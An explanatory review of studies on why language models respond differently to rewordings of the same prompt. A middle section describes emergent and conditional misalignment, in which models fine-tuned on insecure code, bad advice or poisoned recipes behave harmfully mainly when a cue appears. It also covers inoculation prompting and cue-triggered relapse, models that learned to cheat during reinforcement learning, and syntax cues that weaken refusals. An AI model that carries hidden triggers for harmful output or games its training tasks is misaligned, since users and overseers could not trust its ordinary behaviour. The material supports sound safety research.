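### Could the model have memorized the names?

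The ten scores in the table rule out memorized pairs as the whole explanation. If the model had only memorized that Paris goes with France and finished any sentence about Paris the same way, all ten scores would be high, even for prompts with nonsense words or another relation's template.

Memorization probably still plays some part. When the prompt uses another relation's template, the 13-billion-parameter model gives the originally expected name 40% of the time, although the template points to a different kind of answer. The name in the prompt and the expected name seem to have a link of their own, which competes with the link between the template and the relation.

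### Tests on released models

To look for the same problem in existing models, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection made by inserting examples from many tasks into fixed sets of templates. They treated each task as a domain. The tasks included Sentiment140, which involves classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and E-SNLI, which involves determining whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

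The researchers could not see which templates appeared with which examples in each model's training data, so they inferred this from its answers. A template counted as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it answered incorrectly. They then tested the other four versions. Each cell in the table gives in-domain accuracy followed by cross-domain accuracy.

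| Model | Sentiment140, synonym | Sentiment140, antonym | E-SNLI, synonym | E-SNLI, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.72 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.53 |

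Most scores fall across domains, but the sorting method alone would produce some of this drop. A synonym prompt is nearly a copy of the exact prompt, so a model that got the exact prompt right will probably get the synonym prompt right too, whether or not it has linked syntax to a task.

A model's performance on prompts with broken meaning is a better clue. According to Shaib and colleagues, a model that relies on syntax should still do well on in-domain antonym and disfluent prompts. On Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.46 on the antonym prompts and 0.15 on the disfluent ones. It was the only one of the four models that they could confirm had trained on these data. Its scores seem closer to their description of a model that has linked particular words to a task. They call their GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they don't know whether those models trained on FlanV2.

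On Sentiment140, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy was the same across domains with synonyms, fell by 0.45 with antonyms and rose by 0.17 with paraphrases. These figures could all come from a test with only six in-domain and nine cross-domain prompts, in which case a few answers could account for much of the variation. On E-SNLI, no version changed accuracy by more than 0.04. The researchers interpret this as memorization, but the model could also be working out the task from the two sentences, with little help from the instruction.

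Shaib and colleagues also report that links between syntax and domain can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They did not test reasoning models, so their results don't show whether working through a problem before answering would reduce the effect.

### Do models handle familiar phrasing better?

An older explanation is that prompts work better when their phrasing resembles text the model has often seen, whatever their subject. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, but they could not test it by counting how often each prompt appeared in the training data. Only nine of their 108 prompts for AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, appeared word for word in the training data of OPT, one of the models they used.

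Instead, they measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Low perplexity suggests the text is familiar to the model. They calculated perplexity over the whole prompt, including the article or other input, and averaged it over 1,000 examples.

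For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy on AG News was −0.77, so less surprising prompts tended to do better. On six other classification tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.51 to +0.18. It was slightly positive for film reviews and offensive tweets, where familiar phrasing gave no advantage. For Bloom, a multilingual model of similar size, all seven correlations were negative, but none was stronger than −0.59.

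Perplexity also did not reliably identify the best prompts. On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones.

A correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its results can also come from some other feature of the prompts. On a word-translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the words had both lower perplexity and better results. Among these prompts alone, the correlations for OPT were between −0.28 and −0.38, compared with about −0.45 for all prompts. Part of the apparent benefit of familiar phrasing was therefore a difference between prompts with and without quotation marks.

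Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, came closer to a controlled test by comparing common and rare wordings of the same question. They defined the frequency of a sentence with K words as the geometric mean of its word frequencies:

sentence frequency = (f₁ · f₂ · … · f_K)^(1/K)

where f₁ to f_K are the frequencies of the individual words. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question 20 times, aiming for simple, common words in half the versions and unusual ones in the other half. The researchers selected the versions with the highest and lowest frequencies, and kept a question only if three annotators all agreed that both versions had the same meaning as the original. For GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, 738 of 1,319 questions survived.

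| Model | Accuracy with rare wording | Accuracy with common wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80.49% | 88.75% |

The gain was about eight points for each model, but only about two points on commonsense questions. Lu and colleagues also report that the models solved the common version of every mathematics problem whose rare version they had solved. If so, the rare wording made the problems harder, because arbitrary changes of template would probably produce gains on some questions and losses on others.

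The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. The rare versions of the mathematics problems had an average reading level of grade 6.4, compared with 4.4 for the common ones, and their grammar was slightly more complex. In a translation experiment, the researchers selected 144 pairs whose grammatical structures were equally deep. Common wording still scored 4.8 points higher on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, so grammatical depth can't explain the whole advantage. The researchers also took the frequencies from public word counts, which may not match the tested models' training corpora.

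*FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports how word frequency affects language models' judgments of grammar. When researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to sentences, using the rarest words lowered average accuracy on one set of passive sentences from 80.4% to 65.8% but hardly changed accuracy on causative sentences (73.8% to 74.1%). When they asked the models yes-or-no questions about grammar instead, accuracy on the causatives fell too, from 93.1% to 83.9%. The effect of a rare word therefore depends on the sentence around it and on how researchers obtain the answer.

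### A bound on how much the answer can change

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function and ask what limits the effect of a change in wording. Each layer of a transformer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers from which later layers work. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two wordings at the same layer, let Δh = h₁ − h₀ be the difference between them, and let p(y | h) be the probability of answer token y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point, gives

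log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log p(y | h₀) · Δh

The left side is the change in the answer's log probability. The gradient ∇ log p(y | h₀) gives the rate at which that log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The approximation leaves out terms that shrink with the square of Δh, so it is most accurate when the hidden states are close together.

The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, which gives an upper bound:

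|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

Under the bound, wording matters little if the hidden states are close together or if the answer is insensitive to the hidden state. An image classifier can bring hidden states close together by grouping pictures of the same kind as they pass through its layers. Liu and Chu found no such grouping for prompts with the same meaning. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between hidden states grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising.

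The change can be small even when the bound is high. For example, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the bound is 3.5, but the predicted change is zero if Δh is at right angles to the gradient. A distance of 70 may also be too large for a straight-line approximation, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that leaving out the higher-order terms may cause errors.

They also tested the distance directly by running one wording through the model, replacing its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from the other wording, and letting the remaining layers continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions, the average difference in log probability between wordings was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. In terms of probability, a 12-fold difference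 shrank to about a twofold one. This confirms that hidden states carry the effect of wording, though some increase in similarity is expected under almost any theory when a state is copied from one prompt to another.

Liu and Chu also found that typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by replacing words with equivalents. They suggest that typing errors have the largest effect because such errors change how the software divides words into tokens.

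They also found that in nine of their 11 models, the choice of template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the choice of question did. But some of their 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation. The result may largely reflect how likely the model is to produce a letter next, which is the same scoring problem that Hua and colleagues identified. All 11 models have 4 billion parameters or fewer.

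### Which combinations of words drive the answer?

The two-word interaction that Qin and colleagues calculate is the simplest case of a formula for any group of words S:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, where |S| and |T| are the numbers of words in each, and v(T) is the model's score for the correct answer with only the words in T visible. Adding the interactions of all groups to the score with every word hidden gives exactly the model's score for the full question. The strongest 3–5% of groups are enough to reproduce the output closely, so the researchers can study only those.

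When a change of template altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed direction, so a combination of words that had supported the correct answer now counted against it, or vice versa. Another 43–47% kept their direction, but their strength more than doubled or fell by more than half. Only 3–7% stayed roughly the same. On this account, a small edit to the template changes which combinations of words in the question drive the answer, even though the question is unchanged.

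Interactions among a few words were more stable than those among many. Instruction tuning, larger model size and other factors that lowered overall sensitivity mainly stabilized the smaller interactions and had little effect on the larger ones. Part of this difference may come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one among six words combines 64. If each score contains independent random error of the same size, the typical error in the six-word interaction is four times as large.

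The interactions always add up to the output, so if the output changes, at least one interaction must change too. They can therefore show where a change occurs without showing what made the model respond that way.

### What separates these explanations?

Prompt sensitivity could come from the training corpus because some phrasings are more frequent in it, or because the model has learned to link syntax to domains. If only frequency matters, a common phrasing should help with any subject, but if the model has linked syntax to domains, a familiar structure can help with one subject and hurt with another.

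The experiment by Shaib and colleagues favors the link between syntax and domain as the explanation within its artificial setting. Every template had appeared in fine-tuning, but accuracy still fell when the names came from another relation. Word frequency, as Lu and colleagues define it, cannot explain that drop. Perplexity might, because Gonen and colleagues include the input when they calculate it, and an unexpected name makes a familiar sentence surprising.

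The mathematics results are harder to explain by links between syntax and domain, because both versions of each problem concern the same subject. But rewriting a sentence in rarer words often changes its structure too. *FreqBLiMP* largely avoids this problem by varying word frequency within one type of sentence, and its results suggest that frequency and structure act together.

The hidden-state and interaction accounts are compatible with either cause. Liu and Chu do suggest a link to training, in which a model that represents equivalent prompts differently has to learn each wording separately. It would then have less training on rare wordings, as the frequency account requires.

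The comparisons by Qin and colleagues suggest that the corpus is not the only cause. Instruction tuning helps without changing a model's size or design, which shows that training text matters. But mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than ordinary models even when both used about the same number of parameters for each token. The researchers suspect that changing the template sends the question through different parts of the network. The two kinds of model also differed in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of design.

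A cleaner test would train two copies of one network on the same facts, using a separate template for each relation in one copy and every template for every relation in the other. The sentences would have to state the relation clearly, because the second copy could not infer it from the template. If links between syntax and domain cause the sensitivity, the second copy should answer more consistently when the template changes, and its hidden states and interactions should change less.

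## Can bad training data cause misbehaviour only under some prompts?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to associate a sentence structure with a subject, so that the structure alone changes the answer. It can also teach a model to associate a kind of prompt with a kind of behaviour. Several groups have produced models that pass ordinary safety tests but give harmful answers when a question resembles the faulty part of their training data.

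### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect, in which training on a narrow fault leads to broader and worse misbehaviour, is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report that the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when they changed the test prompts to evoke coding.

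The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to keep gibberish from being counted as misaligned.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also made models misaligned. Correct advice on the same subjects did not. They then looked for what the bad advice had changed using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features. One feature became more active in all the misaligned models. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations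 from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens characters the model learned in pretraining that would give such advice. These characters also behave badly on other subjects. This is the source-mixture idea with characters in place of sources, and in this case an intervention on the network supports it.

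How badly the model behaves still depends on the prompt. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment is typically highest when the test prompts involve the same task as the fine-tuning data. In every subject, models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved more on tutoring prompts than models trained on bad critiques did. The subject made less difference than the task.

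### How far to trust the rates

Reported rates of misaligned answers vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8% for models trained on bad medical advice, 34.5% for bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice. Harmless data can also produce misaligned answers, at lower rates. In *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences gave 5.9% misaligned answers, compared with a published figure of 4.0% for insecure code.

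Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that it appeared after training on unpopular tastes in art and music but not after training on popular ones. Small features of the data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle and sensitive to properties such as response length, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that changing only the format of the training prompts can greatly change its strength.

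The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. When *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) moved this threshold from 50 to 90, the rates changed but the pattern before and after fine-tuning did not. The most reliable evidence therefore compares one model with and without a cue, using the same judge.

### Diluting the bad data

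Dubiński and colleagues made such a comparison with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat, varying the share of insecure code and running the fine-tuning at least three times for each share. They then asked the eight questions, none of which were about code, with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) that asked for the answer in a code-like format.

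| Model | No cue, any share up to 90% | With cue, 20% insecure code | With cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% chat looks nearly harmless on the ordinary test, but with the cue, one in four of its answers is misaligned. Some misalignment appeared under the cue even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern when trained on insecure code and when trained on bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a beginner.

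A short calculation shows why ordinary data might hide the fault without removing it. Suppose a careless character writes 20% of the replies in the training set, all of them about code, and a careful one writes the rest. A model that ignores the prompt can do no better than give the careless character a probability of 0.2, which costs

−0.2 · log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 · log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits per reply

Adding chat to the training data gives the model a reason to learn whether a prompt looks like code, because that cue then identifies which character is writing, and relying on it adds no training loss. If every reply came from the careless character, the model could ignore the cue without adding any loss either. The eight test questions also look much more like the added chat than like the code, so they test the model where the good data has most influence.

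Misbehaviour can also be confined to some prompts when the good and bad training examples look alike. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. For three questions reworded to mention fishing, the sea or seafood, the rates were 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%. GPT-4.1's misaligned answers were less confined to such questions, as it gave some to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

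### Does the harm start at a threshold?

When the cue is present, the average misalignment rate rises steadily with the share of insecure code in the training data, but not in proportion to it. Raising that share from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate by less than three percentage points. The pattern was less regular on individual questions. On some, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and on others it appeared abruptly. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap.

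When the prompt gives no cue about whether the answer will be good or bad, the results look more like a threshold, with misalignment appearing once the share of bad data is high enough. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of question, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health and at 75% for code. Without a cue, the model cannot confine its bad behaviour to one kind of prompt. That may be why their ordinary test detected misalignment from insecure code at 75%, while Dubiński and colleagues' ordinary test still missed it at 90% in a mixture with chat data, although the two groups also used different judges and data.

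Wang and colleagues' persona feature, which is measured inside the network, rose when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The apparent threshold may therefore be partly a result of the scoring, which doesn't register shifts too small to make an answer count as misaligned.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also varied the share of incorrect data, in four fields. Their plots show a noticeable loss of alignment only above 75% incorrect data, and none for code, but they warn in their conclusion of a dramatic drop in safety at 10%. Because of this contradiction, the paper doesn't establish where a threshold lies.

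### Good data afterwards

Developers could instead train on good data after the bad. This worked quickly in Wang and colleagues' ordinary tests. Their misaligned GPT-4o scored 0.1% for misalignment after 35 small training steps on secure code, and 0.5% after training on correct health advice.

Dubiński and colleagues tried the same repair with up to 10,000 chat examples and then applied the coding cue. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, or roughly ten answers in 2,400, which was about ten times its rate without the cue. All the notable cases came from two of the eight questions. The cue still triggered some misbehaviour, but far less than after mixing.

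More misalignment remained in a more realistic setting. In 2025 experiments that Dubiński and colleagues discuss, MacDiarmid and colleagues started with models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the models no longer showed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks.

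### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions in the training data but not the replies. The developer adds a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes the model, and then leaves the prompt out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a harmless example. They rewrote answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned to do both when trained on these answers. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals, the model later answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

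They think the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. For a trait that is either present or absent, the training signal on the model's log-odds is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of showing the trait. If an instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, the signal falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training should change the model's general behaviour less.

Several of Tan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. An instruction that described the fault in the insecure code prevented most emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention the fault did not. They also taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model it was Bob then worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. The same approach worked less well with a character who used capitals.

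Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training its Claude models.

### When the behaviour returns

A prompt can still bring out the bad behaviour in a model trained with inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the training instruction was restored. That instruction told the model to be malicious, so part of the increase could come from the model doing as it was told.

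Dubiński and colleagues avoided that problem by instructing the model to give wrong answers to trivia questions and be truthful about everything else. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers under this instruction. After fine-tuning on wrong trivia answers written by another model, 21.6% of its answers to non-trivia questions were misaligned when the instruction was present.

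Instructions that only resemble the original can also trigger the misbehaviour, even if they mean the opposite. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes secure code could bring the misalignment back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a version of the method earlier in training, with an invented marker word in the instruction. Negating the instruction, or replacing the marker with an English synonym, often still produced the behaviour.

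Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a data set in which 90 answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography and about 3,000 were ordinary. All 90 followed the same formatting request, which the tests also included. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own 31% of the time. Inoculation with a general instruction about role-play reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs, but including the instruction in the test prompt raised it to nearly 100%. Similar, opposite and seemingly unrelated instructions also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

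Inoculation explains only part of that return. One similar instruction raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models that had not been inoculated. In inoculated models, the same instruction produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. A more specific inoculation instruction worked better, and only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

To find out what the effective prompts have in common, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's hidden state just before it answered each prompt with its average hidden state on the inoculated training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two states had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. In another experiment, with capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. So a prompt that looks harmless to a person can still put the model in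 nearly the same state as the training instruction. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not change the hidden states to see whether the behaviour changed too.

### Making inoculation more selective

Dubiński and colleagues found two changes that weaken the link. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong trivia answers instead of another model's, the misalignment rate under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and the similar and opposite instructions produced no misalignment. But Qwen3-32B did not reliably benefit from training on its own answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Both changes make the training more like MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning, which may partly explain why inoculation worked so well there.

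Plain inoculation also never shows the model how to behave without the instruction, because every training example carries it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with a small set of examples known to be free of the fault. They pair these with varied ordinary prompts, including some that forbid the bad behaviour, and inoculate the rest of the data. The clean examples make up 5% of the data, but the model sees them often enough that they make up 25% of training.

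They tested the method in six experiments on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all six, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted behaviour, models trained with the method showed it less often than models trained with plain inoculation. Emergent misalignment was also lower in the three experiments with harmful advice. Plain inoculation with the same repeated examples did less well, so the varied prompts contributed to the improvement. However, averaged over all the prompts that did not ask for the behaviour, the models still showed it more often than models trained only on clean data, and an explicit request could bring it out.

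The method depends on choosing the clean examples carefully. Putting faulty examples among them substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while mistakenly inoculating some clean examples made little difference, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

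## Which changed conditions do harm in medicine, mathematics, code and conversation?

Most of the models that misbehaved under certain prompts did so after researchers deliberately trained them on faulty data. Models without such training can also do worse when conditions change, and how much worse depends on the field and on how the change affects the task. A patient's typing error leaves the medical question the same. An irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem doesn't change the answer, but the solver has to work out what to ignore. When a user spreads a programming request over several messages, the model has to start with incomplete instructions. Studies often call all three prompt sensitivity, although only the typing error tests wording alone.

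### Medicine: how patients write

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect the medical advice. The messages were health questions from cancer patients and Reddit users, and the researchers left out conditions that depend on sex. They tested GPT-4, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Palmyra-Med, a 20-billion-parameter medical model. They then used Llama-3-8B to label each reply by whether it told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get other clinical resources.

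The models' output was partly random, so their advice could change even when the message did not. To allow for this, the researchers also sampled new replies to the original messages and subtracted the changes they found there. The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, for the question of whether to manage at home. The last column covers only cases where a clinician had judged that the patient needed more than home care.

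| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| More hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The changes of case and spacing are the clearest evidence, because every word of the message stays the same. The dramatic and hesitant versions are harder to interpret because Llama-3-8B wrote them, and the dramatic ones were 10–15% longer than the originals. A doctor might also reasonably respond differently to a patient who sounds alarmed. However, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or writing style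 differed.

Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change. The models must therefore have corrected some of their advice while getting other advice wrong, and the average again hid these changes. The average also counts all errors equally, although telling a seriously ill patient to stay at home is usually worse than recommending an unnecessary appointment.

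In a second experiment, the models had to name the diagnosis in 1,333 cases, most in the style of medical licensing exams. This time each of seven changes lowered accuracy, by 5.2 to 9.1 points. The average drop was 7.5 points when the model read a written case description and 7.6 when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the problem is worse in conversation. Oddly, swapping the patient's gender and adding spaces lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Some step common to all the altered versions could have caused part of the drop.

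*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives weaker evidence. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 multiple-choice medical questions from the MedMCQA dataset. Replacing words lowered the share of valid responses from 98–99% to about 96%, and rearranging sentences lowered it to 93–95%. The paper's conclusion calls these figures accuracy, but its definition counts valid responses, and a valid response need not be correct. Some of the replacements also changed the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "auscultation" (listening to the body) becomes "stethoscope".

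Alkaeed cites a more useful earlier result from RAmBLA, a 2024 set of tests for biomedical assistants. Spelling errors had little effect on any of the models, but adding distracting sentences cut performance by 20% for a Llama 2 model and 38% for a Mistral model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. The same contrast between altered wording and added content appears in mathematics.

### Mathematics: new names, new numbers and irrelevant clauses

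In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with variables. They generated 50 versions of each problem, all solvable by the same steps, and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems.

On sets of GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, Gemma-2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the new versions, perhaps because GSM8K problems had leaked into their training data.

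Chance alone can produce a large gap between the best and worst sets. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 equally hard sets will then typically differ by about 18 points. The gap confirms that the models solve some versions of a problem and fail others, but it doesn't show that particular names or numbers cause the failures.

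The researchers then lengthened the problems with clauses that required more steps, and accuracy fell, as we would expect with harder problems. Adding a single clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

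### Do the mathematics results hold up?

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison of original and new problems with 20 of the open models. They used a statistical model that allows for some problems being harder than others:

log-odds of a correct answer = aₜ + b · V + c · γ

aₜ is the baseline for problem t, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. A negative b means the model does worse on new versions. The last term controls for the size of the numbers in the problem, and γ is the sum of their base-10 logarithms. For example, a problem containing 5, 20 and 300 has a γ of about 4.5.

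Without the γ term, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers overall, although the original study reported no significant increase. When the researchers included γ, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points would often not be statistically significant. The reanalysis is more convincing about the variety of causes. Phi-2's loss disappeared when it wrote Python code for a computer to run, which suggests that it had trouble with the arithmetic. Gemma-2B's loss disappeared when the solved examples in the prompt listed the known quantities separately. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

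They did not test irrelevant clauses, but *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) did, using the same 100 problems. Distracting content still had an effect, but only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed. The stronger models were also robust to most changes in format and wording.

Results in Bangla are less encouraging. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), which uses school problems for grades 6 to 8, adding two irrelevant statements lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lost 14.2 to 19.9 points when the problems contained distractors. Qwen2.5-3B, a small standard model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. The reasoning models lost less accuracy, but they used about 3,100 tokens per problem,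 compared with about 600 for standard models.

Models may be worse at filtering out irrelevant facts in a language with less training text. But the distractors also differ between studies, and neither Bangla result isolates the effect of language. In *DAGGER*, the most harmful distractors gave quantities belonging to a related person or thing. For example, a problem about one child's marbles might also mention how many her brother has. Error rates with these distractors were 46–94%, depending on the type of model.

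Added length seems to explain little of the harm. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports a control that added a neutral clause without digits to each problem. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the original when models answered directly, and within 1.6 points when they reasoned in writing first. Much longer additions could have a larger effect.

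Some "irrelevant" clauses are ambiguous. Suppose a problem asks what a customer pays for 20 apples at 50 cents each and mentions that three are bruised. The expected answer is $10, but a reader could reasonably assume the shop doesn't charge for damaged fruit. If a benchmark contains many clauses like this, its score partly measures whether the model shares the author's assumptions. A fair test would use only clauses that human readers agree to ignore.

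### Code: the same request in different words

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, mainly studied conversation, but their experiment also shows how rewording affects code. They split each of 600 complete instructions into short pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and the others give the target, his speed and the melting rate.

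They tested 15 models in three conditions. The model received the original instruction, all the reworded pieces in one message, or the pieces one at a time over several turns. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition. Averaging the published scores over the 15 models gives these results for the four tasks with answers that are simply right or wrong:

| Task | Original instruction | Reworded pieces together | Pieces over several turns |
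|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1% | 65.6% | 50.6% |
| Database queries | 87.6% | 80.9% | 35.6% |
| Commands to other software | 90.0% | 89.5% | 50.8% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 86.2% | 60.4% |

Laban and Hayashi report that models kept 95.1% of their original performance, on average, when they received the reworded pieces together. Rewording lowered scores by six or seven points on Python functions and database queries, but by less than one point on mathematics and software commands.

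For some models, rewording accounted for nearly all of the loss on code. Llama-3.3-70B scored 72.0% with the original programming instructions, 52.7% with the reworded pieces given together and 51.6% with the pieces given over several turns. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell only when the pieces were given over several turns, with 86.4%, 87.2% and 53.0% in the same three conditions.

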